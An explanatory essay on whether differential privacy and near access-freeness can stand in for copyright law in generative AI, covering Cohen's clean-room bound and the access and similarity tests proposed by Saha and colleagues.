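*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2024) argues that neither differential privacy nor near access-freeness can substitute for copyright law. Both treat a model as safe if it behaves almost as though it had never seen the work. But copyright law is meant to encourage later authors to learn from earlier works. They may use facts and ideas freely and copy some original expression, as in parody and short quotation. A guarantee that keeps a work from influencing a model therefore rules out much that the law allows.

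The guarantees can also miss unlawful copying. Suppose a developer removes a novel from the training data but leaves in a website that quotes one of its chapters. The model counts as safe because it was not trained on the novel itself, yet it may reproduce the chapter. To prevent this, deduplication software would have to find every quotation, adaptation and parody that contains the author's expression, even where the wording differs.

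Near access-freeness lets a developer choose what counts as the safe model, but Elkin-Koren and colleagues prove that this flexibility has a limit. The developer could choose a model that was trained on a novel but learned only its ideas. However, the final model must stay close to every safe model, so the safe models must stay close to one another. If the novel influences its own safe model, it must also influence the safe models for all the other works.

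This is a strong case against using either guarantee to decide whether someone has infringed, since a model that fails the test may have learned only facts, and one that passes may have copied from a quotation. The case against using the guarantees as precautions is weaker. Cohen agrees that copyright can't be reduced to privacy, calls the idea a straw man, and looks instead for conditions strict enough to prevent infringement. Such conditions may block some lawful uses but must not allow unlawful copying.

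### When differential privacy is enough

Cohen borrows the idea of a clean room from software disputes. A company that wants to make a compatible product gives its engineers a description of what the original product does, but not its code. If their code resembles the original, the engineers still wrote theirs independently.

The equivalent for a language model is a version trained without a particular work or anything derived from it. Cohen calls a user blameless if their chance of producing something substantially similar to the work with that version is at most $\beta$, a small number. Cohen proves that differential privacy also limits a blameless user's risk with the real model, provided the training data is "golden", meaning that at most one item in it derives from any one copyrighted work. Golden data can't include both a song and a parody of it, even if the developer has a licence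 for both.

If the data gives access to $N$ copyrighted works, the chance that a blameless user copies any protected work is at most

$$(e^{\varepsilon}N + 1)\beta + N\delta.$$

Cohen guesses that a careful user could achieve a $\beta$ of one in a million or one in a billion. When $\delta$ is zero, the formula gives these limits.

| Epsilon and number of works | $\beta$ of 1 in a billion | $\beta$ of 1 in a million |
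|---|---|---|
| 2, with 20,000 works | 0.015% | 15% |
| 5, with 200,000 works | 3% | No useful limit |

Cohen gives the example of someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk, with an epsilon of 5 and 200,000 works, and says this person needs a $\beta$ of about one in a million. The formula gives about 3 in a billion. Cohen's figure seems to leave out the factor $e^5$.

The result is therefore of little use for a large chatbot. Cohen says building a golden dataset big enough to pretrain one is "hopeless", but thinks a dataset of tens of thousands of items might be feasible, for example for fine-tuning. VaultGemma wouldn't qualify despite its low epsilon, because Google sampled some documents several times.

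Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Someone who read a novel years ago may steer a model towards its plot without noticing. Cohen believes careful people can avoid this but admits having no good argument for that belief. For practical purposes, Cohen suggests the provider should pay for infringement if the copied work appears too often in the training data, which experts could check without reconstructing what the user was thinking.

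### Guarantees that a plaintiff can test

An outsider may be unable to check a developer's claim that its model satisfies one of these guarantees. *The Access–Similarity Lens* (Saha, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes tests that a plaintiff could use to challenge such a claim. The tests cover two things a US plaintiff has to prove.

- **Access.** This is a form of membership inference. The plaintiff has the work, the model and the rest of the training data, and must tell whether the developer also trained on items that contain the work's protected expression. The result is the share of correct accusations at a fixed rate of false ones.
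- **Similarity.** The plaintiff has only partial information about the work, such as a description, and tries to reconstruct it from the model. The result is the chance of getting close enough, by a measure of similarity chosen in advance.

The similarity test partly addresses the objection that extraction proves little when the tester starts with the text. But the result depends heavily on the description, because a detailed enough one would reveal the work and a vague one would make any model look safe.

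A developer could claim, for example, that no plaintiff can detect access more than 10% of the time while making false accusations 1% of the time. A plaintiff who detects access 30% of the time at the same false accusation rate refutes the claim, but a result of 5% doesn't confirm it, because a better attack might detect more.

Saha and colleagues prove that differential privacy is enough to pass both tests, though it is stricter than necessary. Their proof doesn't rely on golden data. If up to ten items contain expression from the same work, the guarantee has to hold when all ten are removed together. An epsilon of 2 for the group requires an epsilon of about 0.2 for each item, which would probably reduce quality more. Saha and colleagues also construct near access-free models that fail both tests, in line with Cohen's results.

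The experiments used fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Stable Diffusion. Differential privacy made attacks much less successful, while a method based on near access-freeness made little difference. Quality fell modestly. For one set of stories, an automatic fluency score dropped from 3.86 to 3.58.

These results are encouraging, but the formal guarantee doesn't explain them. The experiments used epsilons from 5 to 50. For an attack with a 1% false positive rate, an epsilon of 2 limits the true positive rate to about 7.4%. An epsilon of 5 gives a limit of 148%, which has no effect because the rate can't exceed 100%. The attacks did worse than the guarantee allowed, so a stronger attack could do better without violating it.

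The tests would also be hard to use in court against a large model. They measure what would happen if the developer trained the model many times, with and without the work. A court usually has one finished model, and retraining it even once to leave out one novel could cost far more than the claim is worth.
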